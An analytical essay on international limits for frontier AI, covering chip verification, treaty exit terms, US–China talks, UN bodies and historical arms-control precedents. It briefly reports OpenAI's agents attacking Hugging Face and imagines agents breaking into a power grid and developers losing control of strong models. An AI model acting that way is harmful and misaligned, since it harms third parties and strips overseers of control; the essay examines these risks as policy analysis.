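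Inspectors could already visit declared data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none are removed. Scher and Thiergart also describe chips that could prove their location. Each chip would answer signals from servers around the world, and the delays would show roughly where it was. This would reveal less than a visit, but a state that extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location, so the chips would need much better protection against tampering than current ones have.

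It is harder to check what a known chip is doing. A data centre could keep a register of its jobs and let inspectors re-run some of them to see whether the results matched. If inspectors re-ran a random 1 per cent, a state that disguised 100 forbidden training jobs as permitted work would have about a 63 per cent chance of being caught, and one that disguised 300 would have about a 95 per cent chance. But the inspectors would need a computer that both countries trusted not to leak the code, and building one would be very hard.

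Another method would limit the connections between groups of chips. Chips that train a model together have to exchange huge amounts of data, whereas a trained model mostly receives and sends text. Inspectors could let 128 chips communicate freely while allowing only a little data in and out of the group. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing technology and no access to anyone's code. But researchers keep finding ways to train models with less communication, so a limit that works today might not work for long.

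A secure processor attached to each chip could record what was in the chip's memory, control which other chips it communicated with, and destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

The draft's limits on research would be the hardest part to verify. An idea for a better training method needs no factory and might fit on a few pages. Interviews and whistleblowers could help, but a government that punishes whistleblowers would be harder to check. The Soviet Union hid a biological weapons programme with dozens of sites for years, and a small group of mathematicians would be much easier to hide.

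Scher and Thiergart conclude that countries could probably verify many agreements on AI even if they needed one very soon. That is optimistic, since they also write that the vast majority of their methods need years of development. Their solution is to have inspectors do what the technology can't do yet. This may be technically sound, but it requires the kind of access that states have most often refused. Whatever one thinks of a halt, it is worth starting to develop the tools early, because better ones would let inspectors check compliance while seeing less unrelated information.

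### When a limit should end

Most proposals to limit AI are meant to be temporary, but few explain how they would end. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines earlier treaties on weapons and the environment, including the Washington Naval Treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Montreal Protocol. None set conditions for ending the whole treaty once it had done its job. Their exit terms mostly covered members that wanted to leave early.

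Finke imagines an agreement between China and the members of NATO that caps the computation used to train AI and raises the cap in steps. A good condition for raising it should reflect the danger, be easy to verify, respect national sovereignty and have worked in earlier treaties. These aims conflict; a fixed expiry date, for example, is clear but doesn't depend on whether AI has become safe. Companies that expected the limits to lapse could also spend the last year preparing to race.

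A council of experts could judge the danger better, but governments might disagree with it about which dangers matter or how much risk to accept. The members could instead agree on a list of research problems for scientists to solve first. Companies would then work hard to satisfy the list whether or not that made AI safer, while opponents of AI might try to keep the limits after the danger had passed.

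Finke recommends a fixed period during which a new organization works out the conditions for what comes next. This is a sensible compromise because nobody can write good conditions today, but it postpones the hardest argument until after the members have signed. The new organization would also be an obvious target for lobbying.

Members could still leave in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice. Finke bases the notice period on the fastest construction of a leading data centre so far, about four months. If a country outside the agreement began to catch up, members would have time to respond. But a departing member would already have its chips and data centres, so it could begin a forbidden training run on the day its notice expired. Some proposals would let each signatory hold a key to the others' AI infrastructure and withhold it to stop their work. That would make leaving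 much harder, but governments might refuse to sign for the same reason.

### Cost, power and lost benefits

Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would hurt industry and financial markets and give up the American lead in AI, but they argue that racing towards superintelligence is more dangerous. Companies could still run existing models on monitored chips, but investors have paid for growth that depends on better models. The losses would therefore be large, and they would fall mainly on a few rich companies with good lobbyists. The Montreal Protocol's fund for poorer countries suggests that governments could compensate some of the losers, though nobody has tried this on the scale AI would require.

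The danger of concentrated power is harder to answer. Two governments would initially control the rules for the whole world, and enforcing the research limits would give officials new reasons to question scientists and watch their work. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this creates some paths to authoritarian rule, but they think the current course creates more. Rendall and colleagues support that comparison, arguing that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower dictators inside the United States. Still, a government might abuse its new powers even if superintelligence turned out to be impossible. Narrow definitions of forbidden research and court review of inspections would help.

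Barnett and colleagues argue that a halt would also cause deaths if AI would otherwise have produced medical cures. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent half of those deaths, each year of delay would lead to 30 million more. A halt that lowered the chance of human extinction by ten percentage points would save about 800 million lives on average, counting only people alive today. That is about the number that 27 years of cures would save. If the halt lowered the chance by one point, a delay of more than about three years would cause more deaths than it prevented. If it lowered the chance by a tenth of a point, even a four-month delay would.

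Many people who disagree about a halt may really disagree about the risk. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38 per cent of AI researchers gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at everything. But a delay only helps if people use the time to make AI safer, or at least don't make it more dangerous in secret. Even for someone who accepts the researchers' estimate, the case for a halt depends on how much of that risk it would remove.

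### What the United States and China have agreed

No government has proposed anything like the draft treaty. American and Chinese officials met about AI in Geneva in 2024, and the two countries discussed it again in September 2026 during trade talks in New York. Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* reports that China's commerce ministry called this the first dialogue on AI within the trade talks, led by Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng. Bessent wanted to work out protocols for the main dangers, including runaway agents and attacks by non-state groups, according to now Finance's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*. Bessent blamed OpenAI's managers for the Hugging Face attack and said that AI companies could slow down whenever they liked.

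Xi Jinping visited Washington later that week. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced on 26 September that the two countries would hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes a White House text that refers to "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI, while the Chinese text it quotes simply says AI.

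An incident channel could be useful even between enemies. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese power grid by mistake, the Chinese government might take it for an attack, and a quick explanation could prevent retaliation. But *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would count. In mid-November, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. A government might also hesitate to use the channel, because a warning about its own model would reveal both what the model could do and that its developers had lost control of it.

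According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the United States and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow down. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

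It is unclear whether the round planned for November took place as a separate meeting. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, but when Bessent described the trip the next day, he mentioned neither the choice of tests to share nor the rules for the incident channel. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary by Gilad Abiri, still described the round only as scheduled for that month. Abiri suggested that the countries next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system.

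The Shenzhen meeting produced a statement on military AI. AsiaOne reports that Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the same interview he described a narrower promise, that neither side would launch a *major* military operation without a human. If a general ordered an operation and a drone then chose its own targets, that would break the broader promise but not the narrower one. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reported that neither government had explained how the agreement would work.

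Compliance would be hard to verify even if the text were clear. The same weapon may fire with or without human approval, depending on its software, and an officer who approves every suggestion within two seconds isn't exercising much judgement. Still, the agreement goes further than a 2024 statement by Xi and President Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Norms can matter without inspections if armed forces write them into their own rules and training.

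The countries kept competing throughout. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to tighten China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. Bessent said the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American companies to keep their lead. He also insisted competition would not affect the military agreement. He may be right, since the Cold War superpowers competed and cooperated at the same time, but they had written treaties to refer to when they disagreed.

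### The United Nations and the American refusal

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies on AI, neither of which can carry out inspections or make binding rules. One is a panel of 40 scientists who summarize the evidence on AI's risks and benefits without telling governments what to do. The other is a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, whose first meetings are planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

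The United States objected even to this. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that his government rejected attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". The General Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, and the United States cast one of the two votes against.

The United States has therefore refused weak oversight through the United Nations but accepted equally weak oversight with China. This is consistent with a nationalist preference for reciprocal deals over international authority. It also means that the UN bodies can do little to restrain the country with the most advanced AI, though their reports might help other governments understand what they are negotiating about.

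| Step | Degree of oversight | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| US–China dialogue | Exchange of information | No commitments |
| Incident channel | Exchange of information | No public definition of an incident |
| Trump–Xi statement on military AI | Shared norm | No published rules, no verification |
| UN scientific panel | Exchange of information | Advice only |
| UN dialogue | Exchange of information, perhaps shared norms later | American opposition |
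| The draft treaty | Limits on numbers, a ban on development, and inspection | No government has adopted it |

American chip controls, like other export controls, do not fit on this scale.

### Are the two powers in a race?

Trump has said that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build AI that matches people at most mental tasks. If the United States and China really are racing for a decisive advantage, each has a strong reason to reject limits on AI or cheat on them.

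Rendall and colleagues reply that China does not yet appear bent on reaching superintelligence first. Its leaders don't obviously talk or act in public as if they were, and neither China nor the United States has imposed the level of secrecy that surrounded the early nuclear programmes. Rendall and colleagues quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who thinks "US-associated actors" have constructed and promoted almost all of the story of a race. American technology companies have an interest in that story, since fear of China is a good argument against regulation. The US government hasn't consistently acted as if it were racing either, because it let Nvidia sell China a fairly advanced chip.

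This correction is useful, but a secret programme would not show up in public speeches, and Rendall and colleagues qualify their claim with "yet" and "in public". Chinese companies compete hard in AI, and in 2025 the head of Alibaba said his company was working towards superintelligence. Finke cites an estimate that Chinese models are about seven months behind American ones. That small gap shows that China is a serious competitor, but a country could stay that close while pursuing only good commercial AI.

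The belief that there is a race can be self-fulfilling, as in the stag hunt, so it may matter more than whether it is true. If American officials race because they are sure China is racing, Chinese officials may decide they have to race too. Some of this has already happened among companies. Scher and colleagues note that Elon Musk suggested he joined the competition because he thought it would happen without him.

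Rendall and colleagues describe three ways in which a race could end badly for the United States. First, the country could lose. Second, the race could provoke a war, perhaps over Taiwan and its chip factories, if one side feared the other was about to gain a decisive advantage. AI is harder to count than missiles, so each government might misjudge how far ahead the other was. Third, the United States could beat China but lose control of its own AI after cutting corners on safety, which would make the victory worthless.

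The best argument for racing is that a country with a comfortable lead has time to slow down at the most dangerous moment. The writer Leopold Aschenbrenner made this case in 2024, and hoped that the United States could then set up an international safety regime from a position of strength. This plan would work only if the lead was long enough, the leader chose to use it for safety work, and China accepted the result peacefully. A seven-month lead leaves little time to solve a problem that Scher and colleagues think may take decades.

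Some cooperation would make sense whether or not there is a race, because neither government wants the other to lose control of a superintelligent system. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about its locks against the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Sharing methods for testing and controlling AI would be similar, though some might also help a rival build better models. Rendall and colleagues think such research could succeed even if treaties prove impossible, and it would require less of either side than the rest of Bessent's plans.

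China's position on a binding limit is less certain. In 1964 the Soviet Union refused a freeze on missiles partly because it was far behind. China is much closer to the United States in AI, so it might see a limit as a fair bargain, or as a way for Washington to preserve its lead in chips. An American offer to let inspectors into a few of the largest data centres in both countries would test China's position better than another speech about the AI race. Washington has not made such an offer, so China's silence does not show that it would refuse.

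## Whether agreement must wait for a crisis

The US government may not offer to open its largest data centres to inspection until something goes badly wrong with AI. Some supporters of international rules think such rules usually come about this way, because governments rarely limit a dangerous technology before it has frightened them. If they are right, drafting a comprehensive treaty now is mostly wasted effort, and supporters of oversight should prepare for the first disaster instead.

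### Leicht's argument

Anton Leicht's *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, an essay from March 2025, makes the case in four steps:

1. The leading powers have little reason to sign. The United States can regulate its own companies whenever it wants, and both it and China would have to show closely guarded models to outsiders to prove compliance. Smaller countries have little to bargain with.
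2. Governments disagree about how much AI matters, so they disagree about what a treaty would be worth.
3. Treaties take years to negotiate, and governments will change their minds about AI several times in those years.
4. Useful agreements will therefore be narrow and reactive. Heads of government will make them in a hurry, after a serious misuse, or when an arms race becomes too expensive or a dangerous system spreads to reckless actors.

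For the second step, Leicht cites the muted reaction to an American plan that sorted the world into three tiers for access to advanced chips. The plan put India in the second tier and divided the European Union between tiers, yet neither fought it as hard as he would expect from a government that understood the chips' value. For the third step, he cites the EU's AI Act, which began as a technical law about consumer markets. Once AI became a political issue, senior politicians reopened compromises their officials had already reached, and the law almost failed.

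The second step has held up least well, since by late 2026 Trump and Xi were discussing AI in person. The first obstacle remains, because a government that takes AI seriously has more reason to guard its best models. The third step is also a problem for Leicht's own proposal, because governments that keep changing their minds may drop an agreement made after one crisis when the next crisis shifts their concerns.

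One of his predictions seems correct so far. The United States and China announced their incident channel a few months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and the agreement is extremely narrow.

Leicht does want people to prepare. He suggests writing short, separable proposals that leaders could use in a late-night crisis meeting, and educating officials in countries that often mediate, such as Switzerland and Qatar. He also warns that leaders negotiating under pressure can do great harm, as he thinks they did at Versailles in 1919.

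### The Chatham House paper

In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House paper published in March 2026, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues similarly conclude that rapid progress may be possible only once the consequences of doing nothing are too serious for governments and companies to ignore. They studied three crises.

Wilkinson and colleagues count the response to the financial crisis of 2007–08 as a success. It created a new international body, the Financial Stability Board, and stricter rules, known as Basel III, on how much capital banks must hold. They give four reasons it succeeded: the crisis hurt all the major economies at once, experts understood how it spread, central banks and finance ministries already existed, and these institutions had emergency powers.

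WannaCry, a program that locked computers and demanded a ransom, infected more than 200,000 machines in a single day in May 2017. It cost Britain's health service £92 million, and Britain then reorganized how it handles cyberattacks. But Wilkinson and colleagues admit that the attack led to very little international governance. They say it helped clarify what states may not attack, though in a footnote they trace the UN's norms on the subject to 2015, two years before WannaCry.

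The paper's third case, COVID-19, is a failure. The pandemic officially killed more than seven million people but led to few lasting arrangements for handling the next global emergency. Governments argued about where the virus came from, many people distrusted the experts, and the World Health Organization could not enforce anything.

Only one of the three crises led to strong international rules. Wilkinson and colleagues chose the cases for variety, so one in three is not a success rate, but the result gives little reason to expect a crisis to produce such rules. An AI crisis might also resemble COVID-19 more than the banking collapse. If an American model damaged Chinese hospitals, only China would be harmed, and the two governments would probably argue about whether it was an accident.

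Wilkinson and colleagues call their approach "explicitly second-best" and recommend the following preparations:

- Draft treaties in separate parts, with agreed "red lines" that would trigger them.
- Give government AI safety institutes a formal role in emergencies, along with the money to carry it out.
- Build ways to shut down or pause AI systems quickly.
- Set up private channels between governments, and between their technical experts.
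- Arrange joint investigations, so that countries can agree on who or what caused an incident.
- Rehearse.

An American-led draft on phasing down HFCs, the greenhouse gases that replaced CFCs, was ready years before governments adopted it in 2016. No sudden disaster prompted that decision, so a draft prepared in advance can be useful even when the opportunity comes from ordinary politics.

### After Cuba and Chernobyl

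In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Important messages between President Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took hours to arrive. On 20 June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up the hotline, a direct link between their capitals.

The United States had proposed something similar in April 1962, before the crisis, and the Soviet Union had done so in July. According to FAS's *Hot Line Agreements*, the Soviet version was inseparable from a plan for general disarmament. After the crisis, the United States suggested that governments could adopt such measures one at a time. That suggestion fits Leicht's advice about separable proposals.

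The ban on nuclear tests had an even longer history, which Kimball and Boese (2003), in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*, trace to a Soviet proposal of 1955. Formal talks began in 1958 but kept failing over inspections, which Khrushchev regarded as spying. In September 1961 Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, proposed banning tests in the atmosphere alone, since each side could detect these from outside the other's territory, but Moscow refused. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* shows that the Americans and British had drafted a treaty covering the atmosphere, space and the oceans by August 1962, two months before the crisis.

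In July 1963 the three governments settled the final text in ten days, and they signed it on 5 August. The crisis had not resolved the dispute over inspections. In December 1962 Khrushchev had offered two or three a year, while the Americans had mentioned eight to ten, and by July he would accept none. But Moscow would now agree to a partial ban that allowed underground tests. The superpowers tested underground for three more decades, and Kimball and Boese think that ending the visible explosions weakened public pressure for a complete ban.

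The reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. On 21 May the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency called for two conventions, one on reporting accidents that might affect other countries and one on helping after them. The IAEA says experts from 62 countries had finished the drafts by mid-August. States adopted both conventions on 26 September. The reporting convention took effect on 27 October, six months after the explosion, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*.

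The experts could work this fast because the agency had published guidelines on both subjects in 1984 and 1985. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that the Soviet Union had helped write the reporting guidelines. The head of the Soviet delegation said disclosure of Chernobyl was delayed because of a failure to understand how large the accident was, a problem that a duty to report would not have solved.

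Rules for running reactors safely took much longer. Governments adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety in June 1994, eight years after the accident. NTI notes that the convention has no provisions for verification and relies only on members reviewing one another's reports.

| Shock | Agreement | Time taken | What existed beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuban missile crisis, 1962 | Hotline | 8 months | Proposals from both sides |
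| Cuban missile crisis, 1962 | Limited test ban | 9 months | Four years of talks and a draft |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Conventions on reporting and assistance | 5 months | Published guidelines |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Convention on Nuclear Safety | 8 years | Voluntary standards |
| Bank failures of September 2008 | Basel III | 2 years | A committee and two earlier sets of rules |

All the agreements that took less than a year drew on a proposal or text that predated the crisis. These are a few famous cases, but they suggest that crises mostly speed up the adoption of existing proposals.

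### Shocks that led nowhere

After the Fukushima accident of March 2011, Russia and Switzerland proposed making the IAEA's safety standards and reviews compulsory. According to Hibbs's *A Failed Effort to Toughen Nuclear Safety Standards* (2015), China, India and the United States rejected this as an intrusion on their sovereignty. Switzerland then proposed an amendment applying modern safety goals to existing reactors as well as new ones, but the United States feared it would have to close old plants. In February 2015, the members failed to reach consensus on the amendment and adopted a declaration of principles instead (IAEA, *Summary Report*, 2015).

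Governments probably responded differently than in 1986 because they had more to lose. After Chernobyl, they promised to warn their neighbours and offer help, which required them to give up almost nothing. After Fukushima, the proposal might have forced them to close working power stations. By the same reasoning, an AI disaster could easily lead to a duty to report incidents but not to a limit on training.

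Having a text ready does not guarantee agreement after a crisis either. Negotiators had spent more than six years on inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention when the United States rejected their draft in July 2001. That autumn, letters containing anthrax killed five Americans. In December the United States proposed ending the negotiators' mandate, and the conference of member states broke up without a result.

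Shocks can also help people who want fewer agreements. Three months after the attacks of 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush announced that the United States would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, citing the threat from terrorists and rogue states. He had wanted to build missile defences before the attacks. The Cuban crisis led to the hotline, but it also seems to have convinced many Soviet leaders that they needed far more long-range missiles.

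Some crises have no effect because nobody hears about them. The Soviet false alarm of 1983 might have frightened governments into an agreement, but it stayed secret for years.

### Agreements that came first

On 1 December 1959, twelve countries, including both superpowers, signed the Antarctic Treaty. It bans military bases and nuclear explosions on the continent, sets aside the territorial claims of seven of the signatories, and gives its main members the right to inspect any station at any time. Argentine troops had fired over the heads of a British party there in 1952, but no disaster had occurred before the signing.

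The Soviet Union accepted this while refusing inspections at home. It had almost no military secrets in Antarctica, so the transparency–security trade-off barely applied.

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons in orbit and military bases on the moon. The American and Soviet governments had outlined an agreement on orbital weapons by the end of 1963, when nobody had yet put a bomb in orbit. They had some warning of the danger, because an American nuclear test in space in July 1962 had damaged several satellites. Missiles on the ground were cheaper and more accurate, so neither side gave up much. The ban on blinding lasers also came before those weapons were in wide use.

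These treaties show that governments sometimes act without waiting for a catastrophe. Leicht could reply that governments gave up little by signing them, but would give up a lot by forgoing advanced AI. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty is harder for him to explain, because in 1972 the superpowers limited a weapon they were already building, without a recent disaster to prompt them. He might say they were reacting to the cost of the arms race, which is how he explains the Washington Naval Treaty. But if high costs count as a crisis, almost every arms control agreement is reactive, and his theory is little help in predicting when agreements will happen.

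### The Iran deal

Leicht takes the 2015 agreement on Iran's nuclear programme as his model for AI. He likes it because it dealt with one risk from one country, and because China and Russia supported it. He calls it a reaction because governments had long known what nuclear weapons could do. The agreement was also preventive, since Iran had no bomb.

In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed a secret enrichment plant at Natanz. The nuclear deal came almost 13 years later, on 14 July 2015, after several rounds of sanctions. Iran agreed to cut its installed centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, from about 19,000 to about 6,000, and to keep no more than 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium. American officials estimated that these limits lengthened the time Iran would need to make enough material for one bomb from two or three months to about a year.

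The negotiators also found a way around the veto, which has been an obstacle to nuclear enforcement since the Baruch Plan. If a party complained of a serious violation, the old UN sanctions would return automatically unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended, so a veto could only help restore them.

The limits took effect in January 2016, and President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018. He complained that some limits would expire and that the deal ignored Iran's missiles and its support for armed groups. Iran stayed within the limits for about another year, then began to break them. It had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade, by June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites. Britain, France and Germany started the automatic process that August, and the sanctions returned in September.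 Iran, Russia and China called this invalid, and in October Iran declared that the agreement had ended.

Leicht calls the Iran nuclear deal far more effective than many other efforts against proliferation, but concedes that it "did not last". Leaving out missiles made agreement possible in 2015, but it also gave opponents a reason to quit in 2018. A similarly narrow deal on AI might cover biological weapons and omit military hacking, and a later government could cite that omission as grounds for leaving.

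### What a crisis cannot undo

Peter Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, asks whether governments will still be able to restrain AI once they want to. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and is not the Matthew Barnett of Mechanize. His standard is the kind of agreement that his colleagues drafted, with a limit on training and monitored data centres. He describes 15 developments that could make it unworkable, in four groups:

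| Group | What could go wrong | Can governments reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Too many spread to places that nobody monitors | Mostly with difficulty |
| Limits on training | Better methods let small groups of chips train dangerous models | With difficulty or almost never |
| Dangerous models | Someone trains one, publishes it, or lets it run on its own | Almost never |
| Politics | Economies depend on AI, companies lobby, rivals refuse inspections or go to war | In about half the cases |

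Barnett considers five of the 15 almost impossible to reverse, and all five are technical. Three of the four he considers reversible are political: the influence of AI companies, refusal to accept inspections, and unwillingness to punish violations. A frightening accident might change all three within weeks, but researchers would still know any efficient training method they had discovered.

Each year, better methods reduce the computation needed for a given ability by a factor estimated at between 3 and 60. Suppose a dangerous model first takes 10²⁷ operations to train. The largest group of chips that the draft agreement leaves unmonitored would need about 4,000 years to do that much computation. After seven or eight years of improvement at the slower rate, or two at the faster rate, a group of that size could train such a model in about a year.

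Trained models are even harder to control. A model that took 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train can run on a few, and if a government or company deleted every copy, nobody knows how it could prove it had done so. Barnett therefore counts models that could substantially speed up AI research as dangerous, even if they could do no great harm themselves. AI already does a growing share of the research at leading companies, so such models may arrive soon.

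Whether it is reasonable to wait for a crisis depends on how likely one is to come before the option to agree a limit disappears. Barnett gives no probabilities, so the figures here are invented. Suppose a crisis serious enough to move governments arrives at a rate of 10 per cent a year, and the option disappears at a rate of 15 per cent a year. The crisis then comes first 40 per cent of the time. If a third of such crises lead to a real limit, the overall chance of getting one is about 13 per cent. Cutting the rate at which the option disappears to 5 per cent raises that chance to 22 per cent, even if no government becomes more willing to cooperate.

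Barnett proposes five measures that he thinks would cost relatively little today:

1. Find out where the advanced chips are, fight smuggling, and build location tracking into new ones.
2. Keep chip production concentrated in a few places, partly by restricting exports of the machines that make chips.
3. Pay for research on monitoring what chips are doing.
4. Require AI companies to report their models' abilities and any incidents, and protect whistleblowers.
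5. Start sharing information with China, such as the locations of large data centres.

The second measure, export restrictions, is the most doubtful because it gives China more reason to build its own chip industry, and so may eventually produce the second supplier it is meant to prevent. It also makes the fifth measure harder.

Barnett admits that nobody can identify the point of no return in advance, and concludes that governments should act early. That is sensible for measures that require little sacrifice. But the point may already have passed or may be decades away, so the uncertainty is a weaker argument for measures that require a lot. Even if governments lost the ability to enforce a limit on training, they could also still keep a hotline or a rule about human control of weapons.

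### What each side would have to concede

If Barnett is right, Leicht has to concede that drafting treaties in advance is not enough. A president who wanted to stop dangerous training the day after a disaster would need to know where the chips were. Somebody would have to build a tracking system beforehand, while governments were still unconvinced. Leicht could answer that a country can do much of this alone and for ordinary reasons, such as catching smugglers.

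If Leicht is right, Barnett has to concede that governments may keep the option open and never use it. He would also have to treat his colleagues' draft as a set of separate provisions, since leaders in a hurry would probably adopt the section on reporting incidents and leave out the ban on research.

The Chatham House paper lists loss of control over an AI system among the crises that might bring governments together. If Barnett is right, it is safe to hope for such a crisis only while AI systems are weak, because losing control of a strong enough system could leave governments no chance to act afterward.

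Leicht and Barnett would still disagree about anything that requires China's help before a crisis. The two governments could test who is right by exchanging the locations of their large data centres. This would reveal little, because satellites can already see most of them. If the governments could not agree even on that, it would be good evidence for Leicht's view.
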